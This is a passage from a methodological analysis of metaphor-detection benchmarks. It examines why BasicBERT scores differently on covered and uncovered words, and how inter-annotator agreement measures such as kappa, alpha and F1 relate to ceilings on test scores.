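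The last column of the table gives BasicBERT's scores without step 3, the comparison with literal examples. If that comparison caused the gap, removing it should make covered and uncovered words score about the same.

On VUA18 the gap stays: 80.7 for covered words and 66.5 for uncovered ones, a difference of 14.2 points instead of 13.8. On VUA20 it shrinks from 6.5 points to 5.1. So the comparison with literal examples accounts for perhaps 1.4 points of the VUA20 gap and for none that we can detect on VUA18. (Step 3 even seems to add 0.8 points to the uncovered words of VUA18, for which it has no literal examples to use. That is probably noise.)

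This gives a second estimate of how much the missing literal examples lower the score. Step 3 raises the score on covered words by 0.4 points on VUA18 and 1.4 on VUA20. If literal examples helped the uncovered words by the same amounts, the overall score would rise by less than 0.1 points on VUA18 and by 0.3 on VUA20. These estimates are probably too low, because a newly labelled sentence would also train the rest of the detector, and rare words might benefit more than common ones. Even so, they are far below 2.1 and 1.4.

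Function words also explain part of the gap on VUA18. BasicBERT scores nearly the same on the uncovered words of both tests (67.3 and 68.2), but on covered words it scores 81.1 on VUA18 and 74.7 on VUA20. Nearly all the function words that raise VUA18 scores must be covered. In Neidlein and colleagues' analysis of the all-words version, 125 words with more than 100 training examples each made up 27,997 of the 50,175 test items. The comparison is imperfect because VUA20 also has a larger training set, but function words could easily account for half of the VUA18 gap.

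Rarity matters among the other words. Neidlein and colleagues also grouped the test items of the all-words version by how often the word occurs in training. Their BERT detector has no component for basic meanings, yet its F1 climbs steadily:

| Training examples of the word, with either label | Test items | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,847 | 53.5 |
| 1–10 | 7,631 | 70.3 |
| 11–50 | 6,895 | 79.5 |
| 51–100 | 2,805 | 85.7 |
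| More than 100 | 27,997 | 86.0 |

Scores rise most, by nearly 17 points, between words with no examples and words with a few. DeepMet, which won the 2020 shared task, has a similar rise on content words, from 61.1 to 71.8. These counts combine literal and metaphorical examples, so we can't tell from them which label helps.

Some metaphors in rare words are also intrinsically harder to recognise. Neidlein and colleagues used novelty ratings and found that, among unseen words, BERT recognised 66 percent of the most conventional metaphors but only 38 percent of the most novel ones. A literal example of the word might not help much with a new metaphor.

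Prevalence probably works in the opposite direction. Half of G + D roughly estimates the number of metaphors in a group, provided that the detector marks about as many words as the annotators did. By this estimate, metaphors make up about 19 percent of the uncovered items and 14 percent of the covered ones in VUA18, and 21 and 17 percent in VUA20. Higher prevalence should make a high F1 easier to get, so the gap might be wider at equal prevalence.

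The estimate also helps in counting the metaphor-only words. Only about 14 percent of Neidlein and colleagues' unseen items were metaphors. Each test set would therefore need a few hundred metaphor-only items to raise the share of metaphors among all uncovered items to 19 or 21 percent. That is more than the subtraction suggested, but around nine in ten uncovered items would still be unseen.

### Taking the examples away

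Comparing covered with uncovered words always mixes the effect of missing examples with the effects of rarity. Kurtyigit and colleagues avoided this by removing the examples of 30 common verbs from the training data. Their classifier scored 14.5 points lower on those verbs than on 30 others whose examples stayed in.

Rarity can't explain this result, because each removed verb had at least 20 uses in the training set and "go" had 660. The proportion of metaphors can't explain it either. Kurtyigit and colleagues chose ten mostly metaphorical verbs, ten mostly literal ones and ten mixed ones, so that about half of the test items were metaphors. They balanced the verbs they kept in the same way, but less exactly because they had fewer candidates.

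Easier sentences may explain part of the gap between the two scores. Kurtyigit and colleagues describe the scores as converging once a blank hides the verb, but the scores still differ by 6.5 points. If easier sentences account for that difference, the other 8 points or so would come from what the classifier learned about the verbs themselves.

In another test, they gave a simple classifier only the verb's vector, without the sentence. It scored 68.9 on verbs with training examples and 55.1 on verbs without them, where random guessing would score about 50. Without the sentence, the classifier can't compare a verb's contextual meaning with its basic one, so it can only learn which verbs annotators usually mark as metaphors. Some of the benefit of labelled examples may therefore come from learning a word's usual label, which has little to do with its basic meaning.

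The size of the 14.5-point difference is uncertain. With 300 and 600 test items, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, even before accounting for each set having only 30 verbs. Kurtyigit and colleagues also used a single training run for the comparison.

In a shared task on idioms, *SemEval-2022 Task 2*, Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues (2022) had systems classify phrases such as "old hat" as idiomatic or literal in English, Portuguese and Galician sentences. In one setting, none of the test phrases occurred in the training data. In the other, the organisers added one idiomatic and one literal example of each test phrase where they could find them, 349 sentences in all. They scored systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the idiomatic and literal classes.

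With one or two example sentences per phrase added to the training data, the best score rose from 89.0 to 93.9 and the organisers' baseline rose from 65.4 to 86.5. The examples seem to have helped a great deal, but the two settings differed in other ways too. The baseline used a different input format in each setting, and the added sentences included the only Galician training data. In English alone, the baseline still rose from 70.7 to 88.6. The best scores came from different teams, and the team that won without the examples improved only from 89.0 to 90.2 with them.

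Neither experiment isolates literal examples. Kurtyigit and colleagues removed both labels together, and Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues added both together. A cleaner experiment would pick a set of common words with plenty of literal and metaphorical uses, such as "back", and train the same detector on four versions of the data:

- the full training set
- the training set without the literal examples of the chosen words
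- the training set without an equal number of their metaphorical examples
- the training set without an equal number of examples of other words

All four detectors would then be tested on the same items. The last version would show how much a smaller training set lowers performance by itself, and the third would show whether losing literal examples is worse than losing metaphorical ones.

Without literal examples, the chosen words appear only as metaphors, so any detector may learn to always mark them as metaphors, whether or not it uses basic meanings. The experiment should therefore test BasicBERT both with and without step 3. If removing the literal examples lowers the full detector's score more than the reduced one's, the extra drop measures how much comparing a word with its basic meaning helps.

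A version that needs less compute would skip retraining and make the finished BasicBERT treat covered words as uncovered, using the vector of the word alone instead of the average over literal examples. The drop in F1 would show how much the detector relies on those examples, though it might exaggerate their value because the detector was trained with them.

### Missing examples and missing answers

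When labels are missing from a dataset, a system can learn less from the training set and gets less credit on the test set for what it has learned. DocRED, a benchmark for extracting facts from Wikipedia articles, has had both problems, and researchers have measured each.

A system tested on DocRED has to list the relations in an article, for example that Max Martin produced a certain Taylor Swift song. The original annotators checked suggestions from a database and a program instead of searching each article for every relation, and they left out much that neither had suggested. The article that names Martin also names Shellback as a producer of the song, but DocRED lists only Martin. In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) had annotators check many more suggestions and added relations that follow logically from others, which raised the average number of relations per evaluation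 article from about 12 to 35.

Tan and colleagues then trained the same system once on the original labels and once on the completed ones, and tested both versions on completed labels. The F1 was 47.6 with the original training labels and 78.3 with the completed ones. Nearly all the difference was in recall, which rose from 32.1 to 69.4. The original training set had in effect labeled many true relations as false. Training on the original labels with only a tenth of the negative examples raised the F1 to 62.4.

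Incomplete test labels, by contrast, can change which method scores best. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (Sun, 2026) scored the same lists of relations, extracted from 998 articles by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, against both the original labels and a completed set. One method, Self-Refine, has the model criticise and revise its own list. Another has a program check the list against rules, such as that marriage goes both ways, and report any breaches to the model. Self-Refine came first on the original labels with 32.9, while the rule-checking method came fifth with 29.4. On the completed labels, the rule-checking method came first with 29.6 and Self-Refine fell to 27.2.

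Self-Refine had deleted 6,942 relations from the model's lists. According to the original labels, 14 percent of these were correct, but according to the completed labels 31 percent were. Many of the deletions that looked like corrections were therefore mistakes. (The completed version also changed some of the names that systems have to match, so missing relations may not explain the whole reversal.)

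In their 2024 paper on challenging metaphors, Li and colleagues decided not to call a metaphor hard just because a trained word-sense classifier got it wrong. The largest training set for such classifiers lacks many metaphorical senses, so an error may be due to missing training data rather than the difficulty of the task. Word-sense tests can also omit the right sense from the list of options.

The uncovered words in the metaphor tests reflect a gap only in the training data. Annotators labelled every word of the Amsterdam corpus, so each of the 5,122 uncovered items in VUA18 has a gold label, and a detector that matched all of those labels would get full credit.

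## How agreement between annotators is measured

The claim that BasicBERT has reached an upper bound on VUA18 relies on one figure, an agreement of "around 0.8" between annotators. If this were the percentage of words that two annotators labeled the same way, it would be low, because someone who never marked a metaphor would match the labels more often.

### Two annotators and 1,000 words

Suppose Anna and Ben label the same 1,000 words:

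| | Ben: metaphor | Ben: not metaphor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: metaphor | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Anna: not metaphor | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of items to which both annotators give the same label, here (90 + 860) / 1,000, or 95 percent. It is easy to understand and works well enough when the labels are about equally common, but, like accuracy, it is misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the others. *What the MIPVU protocol doesn’t tell you (even though it mostly does)* (Nacey, Krennmayr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an imaginary monkey that has learned to press the "not metaphor" key every time. The monkey would agree with Anna on 88 percent of the words.

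Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It suits two annotators who have both labelled every item. If Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

To calculate Pₑ, Cohen assumed that each annotator assigns labels at random, but at their own usual rate. Anna and Ben would then both mark a word with probability 0.12 × 0.11 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.88 × 0.89, so Pₑ is the sum, 0.7964. Their kappa is (0.95 − 0.7964) / (1 − 0.7964), or 0.75. The monkey's kappa with Anna is exactly 0.

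Another option is to treat Anna's labels as the gold labels and compute Ben's F1, which is 2 × 90 / (120 + 110), or 78.3 percent. Swapping the two people exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 the same. The 860 words that neither marked are not used in the calculation. F1 is therefore useful when annotators mark stretches of text of any length, because there is no definite number of unmarked stretches to count. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes F1 as a common choice for such tasks.

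### More annotators and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa handles any number of annotators, provided that every item has the same number of labels. For item *i*, let m be the number of annotators and nᵢⱼ the number who chose label *j*. The share of annotator pairs who agree on the item is

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (m(m − 1)).

Fleiss replaced Pₒ in the formula for kappa with the average of Pᵢ over all items. To get Pₑ, he pooled all the annotators' labels, found each label's share of the total, and added up the squares of these shares.

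*Metaphor in usage* (Steen, Dorst and colleagues, 2010), which describes the VU Amsterdam corpus, includes a 79-word passage about the cost of training staff that four analysts marked independently for metaphor. All four marked 16 words, such as "narrow" in "the narrow accountancy viewpoint", and left 50 unmarked. They disagreed on the other 13. Two analysts marked "resource" in "human resource", so two of the six possible pairs agreed and Pᵢ, the agreement on that word, is 1/3. Only one marked "justify", so three pairs agreed and Pᵢ is 1/2. The average Pᵢ over the passage is 0.914. The analysts made 83 of a possible 316 marks, or 26.3 percent, so Pₑ, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.263² + 0.737², or 0.613. Fleiss' kappa for the passage is therefore (0.914 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or 0.78.

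Krippendorff's alpha also works when some annotators have skipped some items. It compares the observed disagreement Dₒ with the disagreement Dₑ that would result from shuffling all the labels among the items:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

For Anna and Ben, the observed disagreement (Dₒ) is 0.05 and the disagreement expected by chance (Dₑ) is 0.2037, so alpha, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, is 0.75. For ratings on a scale, alpha can count two ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than two that are far apart.

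Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and alpha are all 0.75 here because Anna and Ben mark nearly the same number of words. If Anna instead marked 200 words and Ben marked 50 of those and no others, Cohen's kappa would be 0.35, while Fleiss' kappa and alpha would both be 0.31. Alpha pools the labels as Fleiss' kappa does and is nearly identical to it, although James writes that alpha for two annotators is equivalent to Cohen's kappa.

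### The same raw agreement with fewer metaphors

Now go back to the first table and keep the 50 disagreements, but change how many of the other 950 words are metaphors. Raw agreement stays at 95 percent:

| Anna's share of metaphors | Words both mark | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | F1 | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470 | 95% | 0.90 | 94.9 | 0.90 |
| 12% | 90 | 95% | 0.75 | 78.3 | 0.94 |
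| 4% | 10 | 95% | 0.26 | 28.6 | 0.95 |

Some statisticians see the fall in kappa as a defect. One remedy is AC1, shown in the last column, which estimates chance agreement in a way that stays low when one label is rare. James notes that some recent studies with very uneven labels report it next to kappa. For metaphor, though, the low kappa in the last row seems fair, because Anna and Ben agree on only 10 of the 60 words that either of them marked, which is not apparent from an AC1 of 0.95.

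*Guidelines for the Annotation of Deliberate Linguistic Metaphor* (Dipper, Roussel and colleagues, 2024) reviews an earlier study in which two annotators looked for metaphors that supported the writer's argument in 116 student essays. On average, each annotator marked 4.86 percent of the words, and at least one of them marked 6.83 percent. Both therefore marked the same 2.89 percent, which gives a raw agreement of 96 percent and an F1 of 59 percent. The reported kappa is 0.575.

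In the Amsterdam corpus, metaphors make up 7.7 percent of the words in conversation and 18.5 percent in academic writing. If pairs of annotators disagreed on 4 percent of the words in both genres, Fleiss' kappa would be 0.72 for conversation and 0.87 for academic writing.

### What a single figure leaves out

"Chance" in these formulas depends on an assumption about how annotators would guess, although annotators read the text and usually have a reason for their label. Bennett's S, an early measure, assumes that guesses fall equally on all labels, which gives Anna and Ben 0.90 in every row of the table above. Agreement on the same 1,000 labelled words is therefore 0.75, 0.90 or 0.94, depending on the assumption about guessing.

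Missing labels can raise the score if annotators skip the hard items. If Ben had left half of the 50 disputed words unlabeled, alpha would have been 0.86 instead of 0.75. The Amsterdam team dropped a few files from its corpus because their content was too hard to follow, and set aside 401 words, nearly all from conversation, because their meaning in context was completely unclear.

Agreement figures also don't show where the disagreements fall. Two different situations could produce Anna and Ben's table. They might both be careful but make occasional slips, spread over all 1,000 words. Or they might agree perfectly on 900 easy words and toss a coin for each of 100 hard ones, which would lead to about 50 disagreements. Kappa is 0.75 in both cases. A third annotator could correct most of the slips, but any vote would still leave the labels of the 100 hard words arbitrary.

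The Amsterdam passage looks more like the second situation, because the analysts' disagreements were not independent slips. Of its 79 words, 29 were marked by at least one of the four analysts, and they disagreed on 13 of these. They also had individual habits. One analyst was the only one to mark "training", and did so both times it occurred, while another was the only one to mark "terms" both times.

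### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Two of the four analysts marked "cost" in "people are a cost". Only one of those two marked the word when it appeared again later in the sentence. The other may have seen a difference between the two uses, or may have been inconsistent.

Researchers rarely check how often annotators agree with their own earlier labels. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported this. They then took 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing items on which the original annotators had disagreed, and had 16 people label them twice, two weeks apart. The tasks were to judge whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive or negative, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a word referred to something.

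When annotators answered the same question twice, they gave the same answer 74.2 percent of the time, ranging from 69.2 percent for sentiment to 80.5 percent for reference. Two different annotators gave the same answer 66.7 percent of the time.

Participants disagreed with their own earlier answers on about 26 percent of the items and with each other on about 33 percent. If all participants had had the same probability of giving each answer to a given item, the two rates would have been equal. Lasting differences of opinion therefore seem to account for only about 7 of the 33 points, and most of the disagreement could have arisen between two labels from the same person. Some participants may have remembered their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

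These percentages would be too pessimistic for ordinary text, because Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose contested items. Only 16 of the 30 annotators finished both rounds, and some of the inconsistency may be due to inattention.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped the two rates would separate subjective items, on which each person holds a steady but different view, from ambiguous ones, on which each person's own answers vary. This didn't work. Two researchers sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their agreement with each other was between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and the categories did not predict how consistent the annotators had been.

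### Choosing and reporting a measure

James advises matching the measure to the kind of label, the number of annotators and whether any labels are missing. Researchers should also report who labelled what, how common each label is, where annotators disagree and a confidence interval. A significance test is a poor substitute for the interval because it shows only that agreement is better than chance.

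If we treat the words as independent, a rough 95 percent interval for Anna and Ben's kappa is 0.69 to 0.82, so a thousand words are too few to distinguish a kappa of 0.75 from one of 0.8.

Verbal grades such as "moderate" add little to a kappa value. A kappa of 0.75 is "moderate" on the scale that Nacey and colleagues use but "substantial" on an older scale by Landis and Koch. James notes that no such thresholds are universally accepted.

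High agreement also doesn't mean that the labels are right. James points out that oversimplified guidelines can produce it, and the Amsterdam corpus has a small example. The team found it hard to separate the basic meanings of "for" and "of" from their other meanings, so it labelled all 6,180 occurrences as not metaphorical. Annotators who follow this rule agree perfectly on 3.3 percent of the corpus without considering what the words mean. (The rule also means that "for" in "for years" counts as a literal example for BasicBERT.)

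### Where the corpus's figure of 0.8 comes from

Leong and colleagues report a kappa of "around 0.8" but don't say which test it comes from. Steen and colleagues describe five reliability tests that the Amsterdam team ran while annotating the corpus, each covering between 713 and 1,940 words, for a total of 6,659. Four analysts labelled each text independently, before any discussion. The team changed during the project, but two of the four analysts took part throughout.

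The mean Fleiss' kappa was about 0.85, and all four analysts gave the same label to about 92 percent of the words. The test covered only whether a word is related to metaphor, because finer categories such as direct metaphor were too rare. Steen and colleagues also tested whether some analysts marked more words than others, and the differences were often statistically significant. In the printed passage, one analyst marked 18 words and two others marked 22.

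The kappa of 0.85 may be slightly high for the corpus as a whole. The corpus's average rate of metaphor is 13.6 percent. At that rate, unanimous agreement on 92 percent of the words would give a kappa of about 0.82 if disagreements usually split the analysts as they did in that passage. The kappa may be higher because the test texts contained more metaphors than average, although rounding could explain part of the difference.

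Dipper and colleagues report a wider range for the Amsterdam team's studies, with Fleiss' kappas from 0.70 to 0.96 on English and Dutch texts. They don't say which language or test produced the lowest and highest values, or how many words and annotators were involved. The range is compatible with a mean of 0.85 for the five English tests. Different rates of metaphor could explain much of the spread, as the calculation for conversation and academic writing suggests.

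| Test | Material | Annotators | Agreement | When taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steen and colleagues, metaphor or not | Five texts, 6,659 words | Four per text | Mean Fleiss' kappa about 0.85 | Before discussion |
| Amsterdam studies, as summarised by Dipper and colleagues | English and Dutch texts | Not stated | Fleiss' kappa 0.70 to 0.96 | Not stated |
| Steen and colleagues, whether a word such as "one" refers back | Over 2,000 words | Pairs | Mean kappa 0.79 | Not stated |
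| German version of MIPVU, as summarised by Dipper and colleagues | 559 sentences | Not stated | Fleiss' kappa 0.71 | Not stated |
| Nacey and colleagues, division into lexical units | About 1,500 words of English news | Three | Fleiss' kappa 0.29 | Before discussion |

The third row covers implicit metaphors, for which annotators first have to decide whether a word refers back to another. Once they had decided this, the four analysts agreed completely on which of these words were metaphorical in written texts, but agreed much less in conversation. The team then wrote more explicit instructions and went through all such words again. Dipper and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.89 for another German corpus, but they could not establish which data it applies to.

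The low figure in the last row, 0.29, measures how well three researchers agreed on dividing text into units, such as single words, compounds and proper nouns. Kappas for pairs of researchers ranged from 0.05 to 0.61. All three had published work using MIP or MIPVU, and Nacey and colleagues had them apply MIPVU to two newspaper articles. One researcher classed every capitalised word as a proper noun, although in MIPVU that category covers only names of two or more words that are in the dictionary and have their main stress on the first part. The chapter gives no kappa for the researchers' metaphor labels.

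Nacey and colleagues blame most of the disagreement on misread instructions. Nearly all units are single words, so a few such misreadings can make kappa very low. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well people agree on metaphors. But it suggests that other experts who follow the same manual may not match the high agreement of the Amsterdam team, which trained together and met regularly to settle difficult cases.

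The mean kappa of 0.85 covers function words as well as content words, so it fits VUA18 better than VUA20, which almost certainly scores only content words. It is also higher than the "around 0.8" in the claim about BasicBERT. Treating kappa as a direct limit on F1 needs a separate argument, but even then the limit would be about 85, which is above BasicBERT's 81.1 on covered words.

None of these kappas directly measures the reliability of the gold labels. One analyst labelled each excerpt in the corpus and posted the result for the others to comment on. The whole team then met to decide the problem cases and recorded its decisions for later use. If the discussion did not quickly settle a word, the team coded it as a doubtful metaphor. The corpus has 1,831 such words, about 7 percent of all its metaphors. Steen and colleagues say that this process removed most of the errors and overgenerous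 marks, so the final labels are probably more reliable than those of a single analyst. But the reviewers saw the first analyst's labels before commenting and may have let some questionable ones stand. Measuring the reliability of the final labels would require a second team to label and discuss the same texts without seeing the first team's work.

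## Turning an agreement figure into a limit on a test score

Agreement measures how well two annotators match each other, while a test score measures how well a system matches the labels, and the test score can be higher. Li and colleagues nonetheless treat an agreement of about 0.8 between annotators as the highest F1 any system could get. Many researchers make a similar assumption. Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, call this assumption a heuristic and cite surveys of papers that rely on it without proof.

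A system with access to the gold labels could copy them and score 100 percent, whatever the labels were. A ceiling therefore makes sense only as the highest expected score a system can have before anyone has labelled the test items.

### Why a system can match annotators better than they match each other

Suppose that a share p(y) of all possible annotators would give an item the label y. Two annotators picked at random both choose y with probability p(y)², so they agree with probability

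A = Σ p(y)².

A system that always gives the most popular label matches a randomly picked annotator with probability

C = max p(y).

C is never smaller than A. Each p(y)² is at most p(y) × max p(y), and the shares add up to 1, so the sum of the squares is at most max p(y).

If 80 percent of annotators would mark a word as a metaphor, two randomly chosen annotators agree on it with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, but a system that marks the word agrees with a randomly chosen annotator with probability 0.80. The system's agreement is higher because it always gives the majority answer, while each annotator sometimes gives the minority one. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found the same effect in simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

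A gold label decided by majority vote is even easier to match. If three annotators vote on this word, the majority marks it with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automatic judge graded 168 images. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person, but 0.73 with the majority of the four.

The ceiling for a whole test set depends on how the disagreements are spread across items. Suppose annotators agree on 90 percent of the items in a yes-or-no task. If they are unanimous on 80 percent of the items and choose at random on the rest, the best possible score against one annotator is 90 percent, and using majority-vote labels doesn't raise it. If every item has the same split of opinion, the ceiling is 94.7 percent. All other patterns give a ceiling between these two, so agreement alone gives a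 range for the ceiling, and the agreement figure is its lower limit.

### From agreement to annotators' accuracy

The calculation so far needs no true labels. If each item does have one, agreement can also tell us how often annotators are right, provided that they all have the same accuracy q and make their errors independently. On a yes-or-no task, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

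A = q² + (1 − q)², so q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If annotators are right more often than not, an agreement of 90 percent gives q, the chance that an annotator is right, as 94.7 percent. A perfect system would score 94.7 percent against one annotator, losing points only where that annotator was wrong. Against the majority of three annotators, it would score q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or 99.2 percent.

*TripScore* (2025), a paper on AI travel planning, uses a version of the formula for K labels. It assumes that errors fall equally on all the wrong labels, which gives A = q² + (1 − q)² / (K − 1). Its annotators agreed 71.7 percent of the time on a task with three labels, so their accuracy, q, is 83.9 percent. The system matched a human label 60.3 percent of the time, which under the same assumptions implies that it was right 68.9 percent of the time.

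The paper then divides 68.9 by 83.9 and reports that the system reached 82.1 percent of the "human reliability ceiling". But 83.9 percent is the accuracy of an annotator, so a system that was always right would reach 119 percent of this ceiling.

*TripScore* also includes a check, the share of items on which all three annotators agreed. With q at 83.9 percent, that share should be 59.2 percent, and it was 59.0. This is some evidence against a mixture of very easy and impossible items, which would have produced more unanimous answers. The check doesn't work on a yes-or-no task with three annotators, because pairwise agreement then determines the share of unanimous items, however difficulty varies across them.

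### When annotators make the same mistakes

The weak point of these formulas is their assumption that annotators make errors independently. Suppose that every annotator misreads the same tenth of the items in the same way, and gives the wrong label on those items as often as the right label on the others. Agreement is still 90 percent and the formula gives q = 94.7 percent, but the annotators are right only 85.8 percent of the time.

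| System | Score against one annotator | Score against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| Has learned the annotators' misreading | 94.7% | 99.2% |

The limit on the score is the same, but a system must now copy the annotators' mistake to reach it. No statistic computed from these labels alone could reveal this, because errors that annotators share look exactly like correct answers.

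The Amsterdam team's rule that "for" and "of" are never metaphors has a similar effect. A detector that classified each use of "for" by its meaning would score lower than one that had learned the rule.

### From kappa to F1

Kappa and F1 are on different scales, so we have to convert one before comparing them. Let v be the prevalence of metaphor in both annotators' labels, and let d be the share of words on which they disagree. Each annotator then marks d/2 of the words alone, and the two mark v − d/2 together. If one annotator's labels serve as the gold labels, the other's score is

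F1 = 2(v − d/2) / 2v = 1 − d/2v.

The agreement expected by chance is v² + (1 − v)², which makes kappa 1 − d / (2v(1 − v)). Eliminating d gives

F1 = 1 − (1 − κ)(1 − v).

A kappa of 0.80 at a prevalence of 18 percent therefore corresponds to an F1 of 1 − 0.20 × 0.82, or 83.6 percent. For Fleiss' kappa, the formula is exact even if the annotators mark different numbers of words, as long as v is the average share of words they mark.

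F1 is always above kappa, but the difference shrinks as v approaches zero. This is why the two nearly coincide in tasks such as finding names in text, where annotators leave almost every possible stretch unmarked. (Richie and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement of zero. In the formula for kappa, chance agreement is then close to 1.)

The converted figure is one annotator's score against another, which again is only the lower end of the range for the ceiling. The range also has a simple upper end. For each word, let p be the share of annotators who would mark it. The average of p over all words is v. The average of p² is the share of words that two annotators would both mark, which equals v × F, where F is their F1 against each other.

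Now let a system mark a share s of the words. The share marked by both the system and an annotator is at most √(s × vF), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product. Its F1 is therefore at most 2√(svF) / (s + v). Since s + v is never less than 2√(sv), the F1 cannot exceed √F. At the other end, a system that marked each word with probability p would behave like one more annotator and score F, and the best fixed set of answers does at least as well. So the ceiling against a single annotator satisfies

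F ≤ ceiling ≤ √F.

This result assumes a large test set and annotators who work independently and come from the same pool. It doesn't require a true label or any assumption about which words are hard.

| Kappa | Prevalence | Annotators' F1 against each other | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 14% | 82.8 | 82.8 to 91.0 |
| 0.80 | 18% | 83.6 | 83.6 to 91.4 |
| 0.85 | 14% | 87.1 | 87.1 to 93.3 |
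| 0.85 | 18% | 87.7 | 87.7 to 93.6 |

Steen and colleagues print a 79-word passage with the marks of four analysts, which gives a small test on real metaphor labels. The totals imply that the analysts split three to one on 11 of the 13 disputed words and evenly on the other two. Coin tosses would have produced five or six even splits, so most of the disputed words had a majority answer for a system to learn.

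In this passage, one analyst's F1 against another averages 83.5. Predicting each analyst's marks from the majority of the other three raises the F1 to 88.1, which is still below the limit of √0.835, or 91.4. A passage of 79 words is too short for a precise estimate, but the increase is in the direction we would expect from the argument.

### Testing the claim about BasicBERT

We can compare BasicBERT's F1 of 81.1 on the covered words of VUA18 with the kappa of 0.80 that Li and colleagues cite by converting one measure to the other. BasicBERT's accuracy was 94.7 percent, and about 14 percent of the covered items are metaphors, so its kappa with the gold labels is 0.78. At the same prevalence, a kappa of 0.80 corresponds to an F1 of 82.8. BasicBERT is therefore slightly below the supposed upper bound, even if we accept 0.80 as the right figure.

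A kappa of 0.8 is probably not the right figure, because Leong and colleagues give it only as a minimum and the Amsterdam team's own tests averaged about 0.85. Two analysts with a kappa of 0.85 would score 87.1 against each other, six points more than BasicBERT. The best possible system would score between 87.1 and 93.3 against one of them.

The kappa also describes the whole corpus, while 81.1 is the score on covered words only. Leaving out the uncovered words removed many of the items that BasicBERT found hardest. If the analysts also disagreed more often on uncovered words, their agreement on covered words would be higher than the overall kappa. For example, if their disagreements were split between covered and uncovered words in the same proportion as BasicBERT's errors, an overall kappa of 0.85 would mean about 0.87 on covered words. But nobody has published the analysts' agreement on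 covered words separately, and it could also be lower than the overall kappa.

Finally, the kappa measures agreement between individual analysts, not the accuracy of the adjudicated gold labels. If the analysts made only independent errors and the team had settled every word by a three-person vote, a perfect detector would score about 99 at a kappa of 0.80. The team's actual review probably removed fewer errors than that. Some doubtful words had no clear answer, but the rule of marking doubtful words as metaphors makes their labels partly predictable, because a system can learn which kinds of words analysts doubt.

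One can still make the weaker claim that, on covered words, BasicBERT matches the gold labels nearly as well as two analysts with a kappa of 0.80 would match each other, and clearly less well than two analysts with a kappa of 0.85 would. There must also be some ceiling below 100, because the label of a truly borderline word depends on who annotated it. But the agreement figure does not put that ceiling at 81.1, and the more likely values leave at least several points of room above 81.1. The kappa therefore does not support the warning that further improvement might be overfitting.

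### Better estimates of the ceiling

Other methods use more information than a single agreement figure. The limits they give apply to different things, and only some are ceilings, meaning highest possible scores.

| Method | What it needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of pairwise agreement | At least two labels per item | The most accurate that annotators can be on average |
| Share of minority labels on each item | Many labels per item, from annotators doing the same task | The lowest possible error against one annotator |
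| Corrected estimates for few labels | About three labels per item, with annotators' identities | A range for that error |
| Simulated annotators | Several labels per item and a model of disagreement | A human-level score in any metric |
| Expert recheck | A random sample of gold labels and a trusted judge | The share of gold labels that are correct |
| Square root of reliability | Several numerical ratings per item | The highest possible correlation |

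#### A bound on annotators' accuracy

Xu and colleagues prove a limit that does not require independent errors. Let K annotators label the same items, and assume that an annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right when another annotator is right. Then their average accuracy is at most

U = √((1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(annotators i and j agree)).

Two annotators agree whenever both are right, and under the assumption this happens with probability at least qᵢqⱼ. Averaging over all pairs shows that the square of the average accuracy is at most U². Shared mistakes only raise the agreement, so they make the limit looser but still valid.

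The double sum includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 1. This inflates U considerably when there are few annotators. For sentences with five grades of sentiment and three annotators each, U is 79.0 percent, but it falls to 66.0 percent without the self-comparisons. Xu and colleagues use the lower version in practice because it approaches U as the number of annotators grows, but it is not a guaranteed limit. If one annotator is always right and another is right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no task, they agree 80 percent of the time. The lower version is then the square root of 0.80, or 89.4 percent, which is below their average accuracy of 90 percent.

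Xu and colleagues tested the assumption by having ten people judge which colour or shape was most common in each of 100 generated images, for which the true answers were known. Annotators were right about colours 83.6 percent of the time overall and 85.0 percent of the time when another annotator was right. For shapes, the figures were 54.2 and 58.6 percent. The researchers recommend collecting some true labels where possible to repeat this check.

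U limits the accuracy of annotators but not of systems. Like raw agreement, it is uninformative when one label is rare. For example, four analysts with a kappa of 0.85 at the corpus's average rate of metaphor agree on about 96.5 percent of words, which gives a U of 98.7 percent.

#### Minority labels and the lowest possible error

If we knew the share p of annotators who would mark each item, we could calculate the lowest possible error rate against one annotator by averaging min(p, 1 − p), the share who would give the less common label, over the items. Statisticians call this rate the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes estimating it with this average, which doesn't require access to the items.

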